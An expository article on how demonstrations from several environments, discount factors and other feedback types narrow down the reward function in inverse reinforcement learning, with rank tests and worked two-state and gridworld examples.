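# Using several environments and several kinds of feedback to narrow down a reward function

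## Why behaviour in one environment fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a driver, a physician, an animal or a robot. What it wants is expressed as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

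Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward from which an engineer could build an agent that behaves well in some domain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman had already asked a version of the question for control systems in 1964, and that economists took it up in the 1970s to estimate utility functions.

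People can do the same thing for different reasons, so many reward functions usually explain observed behaviour equally well. More recordings of the same behaviour do not help. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists the remedies that researchers have proposed: demonstrations from several environments or several experts, and other kinds of human feedback. These remedies work by ruling out rewards that a single environment leaves open.

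Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward is acceptable if the only goal is to clone a behaviour and the reward helps with that, but not if the goal is to learn a person's actual preferences. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting what an agent will do after its environment changes also requires the agent's actual reward, because one that merely fits the old behaviour may fail.

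### The setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent at each step is in one of n states and picks one of k actions. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) are the probabilities of moving to each state s' after taking action a in state s. The states, actions and dynamics together make up an environment. The agent receives a reward r(s,a) at every step. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), so only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0.

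A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's value function, v(s), is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards.

If the agent keeps returning to every state, an observer who watches long enough can learn both the policy and the dynamics by counting how often each action and transition occurs. The theory therefore assumes that the observer knows the policy π, the dynamics T and the discount factor γ exactly, and must infer the reward r from them. Any ambiguity that remains about r is not due to limited data.

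### The feasible set

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions compatible with the data collected so far. Lazzati and colleagues, who credit the idea to Metelli and co-authors (2021), define it for an optimal expert as every reward under which no policy earns more, in expectation, than the expert's.

Other kinds of data constrain the reward in other ways. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use each piece of feedback to define a set of rewards that contains the true one. If someone prefers one trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) to another, the set contains every reward that gives the preferred trajectory at least as high a total. Combining the data means intersecting these sets, which leaves only the rewards compatible with every piece of feedback.

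As data come in, the intersection can shrink or stay the same, but it can never grow. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators that each fall short of the optimum by at most a declared amount. They prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if it spends enough of its time, relative to its declared shortfall, on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. The result assumes that the declarations hold for the true reward. This assumption is important because people depart from any simple model of their behaviour, and one false constraint can exclude the true reward from the intersection.

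Feasible sets also give a way to compare sources of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f from rewards to the data each reward would produce with unlimited samples. For demonstrations, f(r) is the policy. They call f *no more ambiguous than* another source g if

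f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

If two rewards produce the same data under f, they also produce the same data under g, so switching from f to g can lose information about the reward but can't add any.

In this definition, g can be either a source of data or a use of the reward, such as computing the best route for a delivery robot. If f is no more ambiguous than that use, every reward still in the feasible set leads to the same route, so it doesn't matter which one the engineer picks. Skalse and colleagues then say that the use tolerates the ambiguity. If f doesn't meet this condition, at least two rewards fit the same data but lead to different routes.

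### Perfect experts and noisy ones

The size of the feasible set depends heavily on the assumed link between reward and behaviour. Suppose first that the expert always chooses an optimal action. Then a constant reward fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Demonstrations from optimal experts can never rule it out, in this environment or any other. A reward that gives the same positive amount for whatever the expert does in each state, and nothing for anything else, also fits. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver that only has to satisfy the constraints may return a degenerate reward like these, depending on how it breaks ties.

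*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to construct every reward function that fits an expert's behaviour in one environment. Each state can have any value, and these values fix the reward of the actions the expert takes. Each action the expert avoids can then have any penalty of zero or more subtracted from its reward. Even perfect behaviour therefore doesn't reveal whether an avoided action is slightly worse than the chosen one or catastrophic, because the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

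A stronger assumption removes some of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues assume in one of their theorems that the expert takes *every* optimal action some of the time. A constant reward then fits only an expert who uses all the actions, but the expert's behaviour still doesn't determine the sizes of the remaining penalties.

A soft-optimal agent chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, but does not always choose the best. A rationality coefficient β sets how strongly its choices follow reward, from random choice at 0 to perfect maximisation at infinity. The agent's mistakes are informative because the frequency of an inferior action measures how inferior it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that soft-optimal behaviour is strictly less ambiguous than optimal behaviour, so noisy demonstrations narrow down the reward more than flawless ones. This holds only if the noise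 has exactly the assumed form.

### What a soft-optimal policy leaves open

For a soft-optimal agent, three equations tie the policy to the reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(β (Q(s,a) − V(s)))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows from it. V is the agent's value function, which in this model is the discounted reward plus a bonus for random choices, equal to 1/β times their entropy.

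Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes the feasible set exactly. Fix a policy that gives every action positive probability, and choose *any* function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

To prove one direction, we take the logarithm of the third equation, use the first to replace Q, and solve for r. This shows that every reward that explains the policy must have this form, with its own value function in place of v.

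To prove the other direction, we take an arbitrary v, define r by the formula, and substitute r into the second equation. The right-hand side becomes v(s) plus (1/β) times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is 1, so the logarithm is zero and v satisfies the equation. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so v is the value function of r.

Behaviour reveals which actions look better than others in the same state. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that behaviour does not reveal how much of an action's attraction comes from immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. Kang credits the theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for a mathematically equivalent model of choice with random shocks.

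Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free values, however many actions the agent has. These are the values of v, one for each state.

One of the n degrees of freedom is harmless. Adding a constant c to v everywhere adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, and a uniform shift changes no soft-optimal policy in any environment of this kind. Behaviour alone can therefore at best leave the reward *identified up to a constant*, meaning that every reward in the feasible set equals the true one plus a number that is the same everywhere. Behaviour in one environment leaves the other n − 1 degrees of freedom undetermined.

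The formula also assumes that the observer knows β. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that behaviour does not separate the scale of the reward from the amount of noise, because an agent with rewards twice as large and half the β acts identically. They set the noise level to 1 by convention and measure all rewards in those units. The theorem covers only a policy known in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general, possibly continuous, states and actions over a finite horizon. In that setting, behaviour also leaves the reward unconstrained for state–action pairs that the agent never reaches.

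### Potential shaping

Any two rewards in the set that Theorem 1 describes differ only in their choice of v. Older work on reinforcement learning calls this kind of difference potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, the γΦ(next state) term from each step cancels with the −Φ(current state) term from the following step, which is discounted by one more factor of γ. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, and since it is the same whatever the agent does, the agent's choices do not change.

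The shaping terms cancel only if their γ equals the agent's discount factor. If the agent discounts by a different factor γ', a term (γ − γ')Φ(next state) remains at every step, and the agent can influence it by choosing which states to enter.

If the reward can depend on the next state, the Φ terms cancel under any dynamics. If it can depend only on the current state and action, it has to include the average of Φ over next states, which the observer computes under one particular set of dynamics. Under different dynamics that average is generally wrong, so the terms no longer cancel.

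### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The true reward is 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the three equations give V(A) ≈ 2.462 and V(B) ≈ 1.765, and the agent stays with probability about 0.794 in A and 0.414 in B. In B, it switches more often than it stays, even though switching earns no immediate reward, because it can then earn reward by staying in A.

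An observer who knows this policy exactly can apply Theorem 1 with v = 0 in both states. The second and third terms of the formula vanish and the reward is simply the logarithm of the policy. van der Laan and colleagues build their method on this same reward, because it gives correct differences in value between policies without anyone having to find the true one. At γ = 0.5 it produces the same behaviour as the true reward. At γ = 0, where an agent weighs only immediate rewards, the two come apart:

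| State and action | True reward | Second reward | Probability at γ = 0.5, either reward | Probability at γ = 0, true reward | Probability at γ = 0, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | −0.231 | 0.794 | 0.731 | 0.794 |
| A, switch | 0 | −1.579 | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.206 |
| B, stay | 0 | −0.882 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| B, switch | 0 | −0.534 | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.586 |

Under the true reward, a short-sighted agent in B is indifferent between staying and leaving, so it stays with probability 0.5. Under the second reward, it stays with probability 0.414, because that reward counts the value of reaching A as an immediate reward for leaving B.

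Other rewards in the feasible set give worse forecasts. Since n = 2, there are two free values. One is the harmless constant, and the other is the difference d = v(A) − v(B), which is about 0.697 for the true reward and 0 for the second one. At γ = 0, the log-odds of staying are 1.348 − d/2 in A and −0.348 + d/2 in B. A reward with d = 4 also reproduces the observed policy at γ = 0.5 exactly, but at γ = 0 it reverses the forecast, with the agent staying in A only about 34% of the time and in B about 84%.

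In Skalse and colleagues' terms, planning for the same agent in the same environment at γ = 0.5 tolerates the ambiguity, but predicting its behaviour at γ = 0 does not. Observing the agent's policy at a second discount factor would determine d, which more observation at γ = 0.5 would not.

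## Testing whether a second environment or discount factor settles the reward

In the two-state example, one number was still free after the observer had learned the agent's whole policy at γ = 0.5. A second observation removes this freedom if the rewards that fit both observations differ only by a constant. This condition depends on the dynamics and the discount factors, so an observer can check it with linear algebra before collecting any demonstrations.

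Cao and colleagues worked out the condition for two soft-optimal agents who share a reward, states, actions and β but may differ in dynamics, discount factor or both. The two agents can also be one agent observed twice. The observer is assumed to know both policies exactly, as before, and both discount factors, which is a strong assumption when the agents are people.

### Two formulas for one reward

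Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two observations. Theorem 1 gives the reward in terms of either one:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

Both lines describe the same reward, so their right-hand sides must be equal. Moving the unknown values to the left gives

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = (1/β) log(π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s))

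Each state-action pair gives one such equation. The observer knows everything in these equations except the two value functions, so they form a linear system of nk equations in 2n unknowns. Once the observer has v₁, they can compute the reward using Theorem 1.

The system never has exactly one solution. Adding c to v₁ everywhere and c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) to v₂ everywhere raises both brackets by (1 − γ₁)c, and the difference stays the same. This is the harmless constant again. The question is whether anything else can change without disturbing the equations, that is, whether functions w₁ and w₂ exist that are not constant and satisfy

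w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s') for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call the two decision problems *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of w₁ and w₂ to be constant. If one is constant, so is the other. It follows that, for such problems, either no reward fits both policies or the policies identify the reward up to a constant (their Theorem 2).

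The shaping terms for each environment form an n-dimensional space. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes the ambiguity that remains after observing two environments as the overlap of their spaces. This overlap always contains the constant rewards. If it contains nothing else, the two environments determine the reward up to an additive constant.

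A second environment can also test the assumptions, because it's possible that no reward fits both policies. Even when the problems are value-distinguishing, n(k − 2) + 1 of the nk equations are redundant if the assumptions hold. If the two agents have different rewards, or one of them isn't soft-optimal, these extra equations will usually conflict with the rest. A single environment can't provide this check, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits some reward.

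### The rank test

Cao and colleagues did not say how to verify their condition for a given pair of environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Write the block

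[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

and stack the blocks for all k actions. The resulting matrix has nk rows and 2n columns. Its rank is the number of columns that are linearly independent. (The second half carries a minus sign in the equations, but this makes no difference to the rank.) Theorem 3 of Rolland and colleagues states that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank = 2n − 1.

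The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to the reward always leaves one direction free. If the rank is 2n − 1, that is the only free direction. If the rank is lower, the equations allow another change to v₁ and v₂. This change can't be a pair of constants, because constants satisfy the equations only in the proportion given above, so it alters the reward by more than a constant. This proves both halves of the theorem. Rolland and colleagues also show that the condition is equivalent to value-distinguishing.

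The test does not depend on the policies, because they appear only on the right-hand side of the equations. An observer who can choose where to watch an agent can therefore compare candidate environments before watching the agent in any of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem for the case where demonstrations are hard to obtain.

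The test also depends less on the model of human noise than the calculated reward does. Rolland and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with any other strongly convex penalty on the policy, and the rank condition stays the same. But the right-hand side changes, so an observer who assumes the wrong form of noise can pass the test and still calculate the wrong reward. The extension doesn't cover perfect experts, or experts whose only mistakes are occasional uniformly random moves.

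With three environments, the observer sets the first formula equal to each of the other two. The matrix then has 3n columns and must have rank 3n − 1. Each further environment adds n unknown values and nk equations. Three environments can settle the reward even when no two of them do, as an example below shows.

### Finishing the two-state example

In the example, only staying in A earns a reward, and the observer already knows the agent's policy at γ = 0.5. Suppose the observer now also sees its policy at γ = 0. The system has four equations in four unknowns:

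| State and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.082 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.266 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.189 |
| B, switch | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.159 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 0.5(v₁(A) − v₁(B)) = 0.348, so v₁(A) − v₁(B) ≈ 0.697. Subtracting the third from the fourth gives the same equation with the sign of each side reversed, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3, which is 2n − 1. The redundant row can be used to check the other three, and here it is consistent with them.

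The agent's log-odds of staying in A also fall by 0.348, from 1.348 to 1, when γ changes from 0.5 to 0. At γ = 0 the log-odds reflect only the immediate reward. At γ = 0.5 they also include 0.5(v₁(A) − v₁(B)), the discounted advantage of being in A rather than B at the next step. Observing the agent at both discount factors separates the immediate reward from this advantage.

To get the reward, the observer sets v₁(B) = 0 and v₁(A) = 0.697 in Theorem 1. This gives 0.118 for staying in A and −0.882 for each of the other three actions. Each value is 0.882 less than the true reward, which is 1 for staying in A and 0 for the other actions.

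Fixing one value in this way also works for larger problems. Rolland and colleagues' published algorithm needs two corrections. It inverts a matrix that has no inverse because of the free constant, and it reverses the signs of the value terms in the final formula for the reward.

### Changing only the discount factor

When the dynamics stay the same, the test simplifies. With a single T, the value-distinguishing equation rearranges to

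w₁ − w₂ = Tₐ(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. The expected value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ at the next step must therefore be the same whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ and w₁ − w₂ are both constant, and because γ₁ ≠ γ₂, so are w₁ and w₂. In Corollary 5, Rolland and colleagues express this condition on constant functions as a requirement that the matrix formed by stacking the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others have rank n − 1.

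So two discount factors are enough if the agent's actions can influence the average of every non-constant function of the next state. The actions in the two-state example can do this because one leads to A and the other to B.

Rolland and colleagues also give an environment where this fails. It has three states and two actions, and the choice of action shifts probability between the first two states but doesn't change the chance of reaching the third. Any two different discount factors give a rank of 4, one short of the required 5. Their figures imply that three different discount factors give a rank of 8, the required 3n − 1, so observing the same environment under a third discount factor identifies the reward.

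Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for problems with a quadratic reward and linear dynamics: any two different discount factors suffice to settle the reward, but only if the action affects the average next state. Otherwise, the agent can't show through its actions how much it values one future state over another.

An experimenter can't set a person's patience directly. But in this model, ending a task with a fixed probability p after each step has the same effect as multiplying γ by 1 − p, provided the person believes the rule and values what follows the task equally in all cases. Changing the dynamics may be easier. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose surroundings change over time while the reward stays fixed, and note that economies change constantly.

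### Trials in simulation

Cao and colleagues tried two discount factors on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to the policy at γ = 0.95 alone, starting from six random guesses. Every run reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none found the true reward. When they added the policy at γ = 0.25, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. They did not check whether the problem was value-distinguishing.

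Rolland and colleagues tested this on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had rank 35, or 2n − 1, every time. Theory predicts this result for random dynamics. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) prove that generic pairs of transition laws have only the constants in common. Failures require some structure that the two environments share, which randomly generated environments almost never have.

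A gridworld is a harder case because its environments share structure, as real ones do. The gridworld has 100 cells, and the agent moves up, down, left or right. With probability α, it instead moves to a random neighbouring cell. The reward depends on the cell and the action, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. Two environments with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 passed the test at a common discount factor of 0.9, and so did a single environment with two discount factors. In both cases the calculation recovered the reward up to a constant.

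All of these trials used exact policies that the researchers computed from the true reward. The results confirm the algebra, but they don't show how well the method works with a limited number of human demonstrations.

### When a pass is too narrow

Small errors in estimating a matrix can change its rank. Suppose an observer mistakes one environment for two and estimates its dynamics twice, from separate samples. The true matrix has rank n, because its two halves are identical. But the two estimates will differ slightly by chance, which will typically raise the rank of the estimated matrix enough to pass the test.

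Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues guards against this by requiring a margin. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions, and a singular value of zero marks a direction to which it doesn't respond at all. The constant always accounts for one zero. The second smallest singular value, σ, shows how far the matrix is from having another. (The theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values.) If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass the test whenever

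σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

This works because errors of this size can change a singular value by at most the right-hand side. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, σ must exceed about 0.025.

Rolland and colleagues also bound the number of samples sufficient to achieve a given ε. The bound grows as 1/ε², but the constants are large. For 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 450 million sampled transitions per action. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer should be enough in sparse environments like the gridworld, where each move can lead to only a few cells.

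The theorem covers only errors in the dynamics. Errors in the policies enter on the right-hand side of the equations, and a small σ magnifies them. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0, where the rank is 3, an error of 0.01 in the measured change in log-odds in A shifts the estimate of v₁(A) − v₁(B) by 0.02. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49, the rank is still 3, but the same error shifts the estimate by about 0.5, which is most of the true value of 0.697.

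Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. An agent with γ = 0.9 earns 1 in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In the first environment its two actions have identical effects, so it picks between them at random, and it would do the same if the reward were reversed. In the second environment, one action in the bad state raises the probability of staying there by δ. The pair of environments passes the rank test for every δ above zero. But when δ is small, the reversed reward fits the agents' behaviour almost as well as the true reward, and a finite set of demonstrations may not be enough to distinguish the two.

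The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the agent's actions affect the next state. In a third environment, the bad state always leads to the good one, where the agent can stay or leave. Under the soft-optimal equations, an agent with the true reward stays in the good state about 66% of the time, compared with about 36% for an agent with the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose replacing the yes-or-no test with the principal angles between the two environments' shaping spaces. A small angle means that some adjustment to the reward is undetectable in one environment and nearly undetectable in the other. With finite data, this angle or σ is the figure to report, since a rank of 2n − 1 describes only what an observer could learn from unlimited data.

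### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

Every result so far assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which is why the two formulas could share a left-hand side. But people may also care about what an action leads to. A courier may earn a fee on arrival, and someone crossing a room may mind only if the vase breaks. Such a reward depends on the whole transition and is written R(s,a,s').

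In a single environment the distinction makes no difference, as Cao and colleagues note, because the agent responds only to the average

r_T(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s').

When the dynamics change, this average changes too, and the observer can no longer equate the two formulas. If the reward can depend on the next state, changing the dynamics can't reveal potential shaping, because the shaping terms cancel under any dynamics. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R adds γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the average. By Theorem 1, this is equivalent to replacing v with v − Φ, which leaves a soft-optimal agent's policy unchanged, whatever T is. Ng and co-authors proved the corresponding result for perfectly optimal agents in 1999.

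In the two-state example at γ = 0.5, an added charge of 1 for each step that starts in A cancels an added bonus of 0.5 for each arrival there. The charge comes one step after the bonus, so discounting halves it to 0.5.

An observer who wrongly assumes a state–action reward may not detect the mistake. If the true reward is a state–action reward plus a shaping term, the equations are consistent, the rank test passes, and the solution omits the shaping term. That solution still predicts behaviour correctly under any dynamics at the same γ, but mispredicts it at a different γ. For other kinds of transition reward, the equations will usually conflict, which reveals that an assumption is false.

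Varying the discount factor as well removes the shaping. At γ = 0 the agent in the example receives the bonus for arriving in A but gives no weight to the later charge, so it stays in A with probability 0.818 instead of 0.731. In general, a shaping term built with γ₁ leaves behaviour at γ₂ unchanged only if some function Ψ satisfies

γ₁ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) = γ₂ Σ T(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) for every s and a.

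This is the value-distinguishing equation for one environment with two discount factors. If that environment passes the test from Corollary 5, then Φ must be constant, so it only adds a constant to the reward.

The observer needs to vary the dynamics as well as γ, because a single set of dynamics reveals only r_T, the reward averaged over next states. Two discount factors determine r_T up to a constant under each set of dynamics, and varying the transition probabilities then separates the rewards for individual next states. Changing the dynamics of only a few state–action pairs at a time leaves the average reward for the other pairs unchanged, which lets the observer align the constants.

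A related problem arises when the reward depends on what someone else does at the same moment. Liu and Lin study a firm whose profit depends on whether a rival is in the market. The firm's choices reflect an average over the rival's possible actions, so a profit that is high when the rival is in and low when it is out can look like one that doesn't depend on the rival. Observing the rival under different policies helps distinguish the two, but changing how the market evolves doesn't help on its own. With n states, B possible rival actions and no restriction on profits, the observer needs at least two sets of dynamics and at least (nB − 1)/(n − 1) rival policies, rounded up. For two states and two rival actions, the minimum is three policies.

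The policies must also differ enough from one another. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 gives the number of policies needed for identification but provides almost no information. Liu and Lin's data on US airlines have this problem. Southwest is active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both it and American appear, so American's response to its absence is hard to observe. In their main specification, the matrix has rank 42 out of 48. Even the most precisely estimated effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs has an interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9 units.

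### Things the agent cannot influence

Some ambiguity survives any number of environments and discount factors. One source is a reward that depends only on exogenous variables. These are parts of the state, such as the weather, that evolve regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a farmer likes sunshine for its own sake. The farmer can't affect the weather, so this liking adds the same expected amount to the return of every policy and doesn't change the farmer's choices.

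Moving the farmer to a sunnier region doesn't change this. The expected sunshine is higher there, but still the same for all policies. More generally, Corollary 6 of Rolland and colleagues states that if the state contains an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

In the equations, let c(e) be any extra reward that depends only on the exogenous variable e. In environment i, its expected discounted total u_i(e) satisfies

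u_i(e) = c(e) + γ_i Σ p_i(e'|e) u_i(e'),

where p_i gives the probabilities of the variable's next value. Rearranging gives u_i(e) − γ_i Σ p_i(e'|e) u_i(e') = c(e), and the right-hand side is the same in every environment. So u₁ and u₂ solve the value-distinguishing equation, and they aren't constant unless c is. A variable with m values leaves at least m directions free, including the harmless one.

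The result covers only the part of the reward that depends on the exogenous variable alone. The farmer's behaviour still shows whether they prefer to harvest in dry weather, because they choose when to harvest. If the farmer can travel to find the sun, the local weather is no longer exogenous, and their behaviour also shows whether they like sunshine.

Rolland and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with wind that pushes the agent one extra cell in a random direction at each step. As they added experts with different wind distributions, the gap between the matrix's rank and the required rank shrank until the fourth expert, then stopped shrinking without closing. They conjecture that the number four is connected to how many wind directions there are. The reward they recovered still produced the right policy under new wind distributions, so it can be possible to predict behaviour without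 fully identifying the reward.

### Restricting the reward to known features

Instead of collecting more observations, one can assume more about the reward. Suppose it is a weighted sum of d known, linearly independent features, r(s,a) = w·f(s,a), with unknown weights w. This rules out any shaping term that is not itself a weighted sum of the features. Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues extends the rank test by adding d columns for the weights and the equations that tie them to the reward. If some combination of the features is constant, the test requires a rank of 2n + d − 1 to identify the reward up to a constant. If no combination is constant, adding a constant to the reward is also ruled out, and a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly.

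They apply this to Strebulaev and Whited's standard model of corporate investment. A firm decides how much to invest given its capital and its productivity, which changes randomly regardless of what the firm does. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which gives 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. The researchers observe the firm in two environments, one with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and the other with shocks of size 0.04.

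Without restrictions on the reward, the matrix has rank 552. Identification would need 799, so the test fails. The matrix has 800 columns and therefore 248 free directions. Productivity has 20 levels, which makes only 20 of these directions unavoidable. The others remain because the two environments are so similar. They differ in the volatility of productivity, but capital responds to investment in the same way in both, so shaping by any function of capital alone cancels in both. An environment with a different depreciation rate, for example, might remove some of these directions.

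Rolland and colleagues then assume that the firm's reward combines three features: its output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1, so output and capital raise the reward and investment lowers it. The extended matrix has rank 803, which is 2n + d, and the calculation recovers the weights exactly. Without the assumption about features, the second environment was not enough to determine the reward.

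The success depends on the features being right, and behaviour can't always confirm that they are. If the firm's owners also enjoyed high productivity for its own sake, the firm would invest exactly the same way. The three-feature model would still fit perfectly and recover the same weights, even though it left out that enjoyment. For exogenous variables such as productivity, the restriction removes the ambiguity by assumption, and no observation of the firm can test that assumption.

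Other restrictions can be tested. A common one is that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues give the condition under which a single environment identifies such a reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues point out that it is the same as the condition for two discount factors. But a given policy may not fit any such reward. In the two-state example, if the reward depended only on the state, the agent's preference for staying in A would depend only on how much more valuable it is to be in A next than in B. That difference would count equally against staying in B, so the log-odds of staying in the two states would add up to zero. At γ = 0.5 they are 1.348 and −0.348, which add up to 1, so no reward that depends on the state alone fits the policy.

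## Turning demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and language into constraints on the reward

So far, all the evidence about the reward has come from watching an agent act. People also show what they want when they compare two plans, push a robot aside, switch it off or tell it what to do. None of these is a policy, so an observer can't put them into the formula of Theorem 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead treats every piece of feedback as a choice that approximately maximises reward, and identifies the options the person passed over.

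### Feedback as a choice

One of the method's two ingredients is the choice set C, which contains the options the observer assumes the person chose from. It can be explicit, as when a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better. Often it is implicit, as when someone presses an off switch they could have left alone.

The second ingredient is the grounding function ψ. A sentence or a button press has no reward of its own, so ψ maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories, whose reward the observer can compute.

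The probability that the person picks option c* is then

P(c*|r) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over all options c in C. If an option grounds to a distribution, r(ψ(c)) is its expected total reward. The rationality coefficient β plays the same role as before. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε, and that the observer knows nothing else about them. The distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with the highest entropy) is this one, and a smaller ε corresponds to a larger β.

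The observer starts with a prior belief P(r) over rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r|c*) ∝ P(c*|r) P(r)

When β is infinite, a choice rules out every reward that does not satisfy

r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) counts how much of each feature the trajectory ξ contains. The inequality becomes

w·(Φ(ψ(c*)) − Φ(ψ(c))) ≥ 0.

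Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections in this form. Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. Doubling w doesn't affect whether it satisfies the inequalities, so from perfectly rational choices we can infer only the proportions between the weights, not their scale.

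### A room with a rug

This example adapts a gridworld from Jeon and colleagues, with invented numbers. A robot has ten time steps to cross a room. The reward gives one weight to each step on the rug, another to each step in a patch of dirt, and a third to reaching the goal. The true weights, which the observer doesn't know, are −1, −2 and 2.

| Path | Steps on rug | Steps in dirt | Reaches goal | True reward |
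|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Through the dirt | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Long way round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

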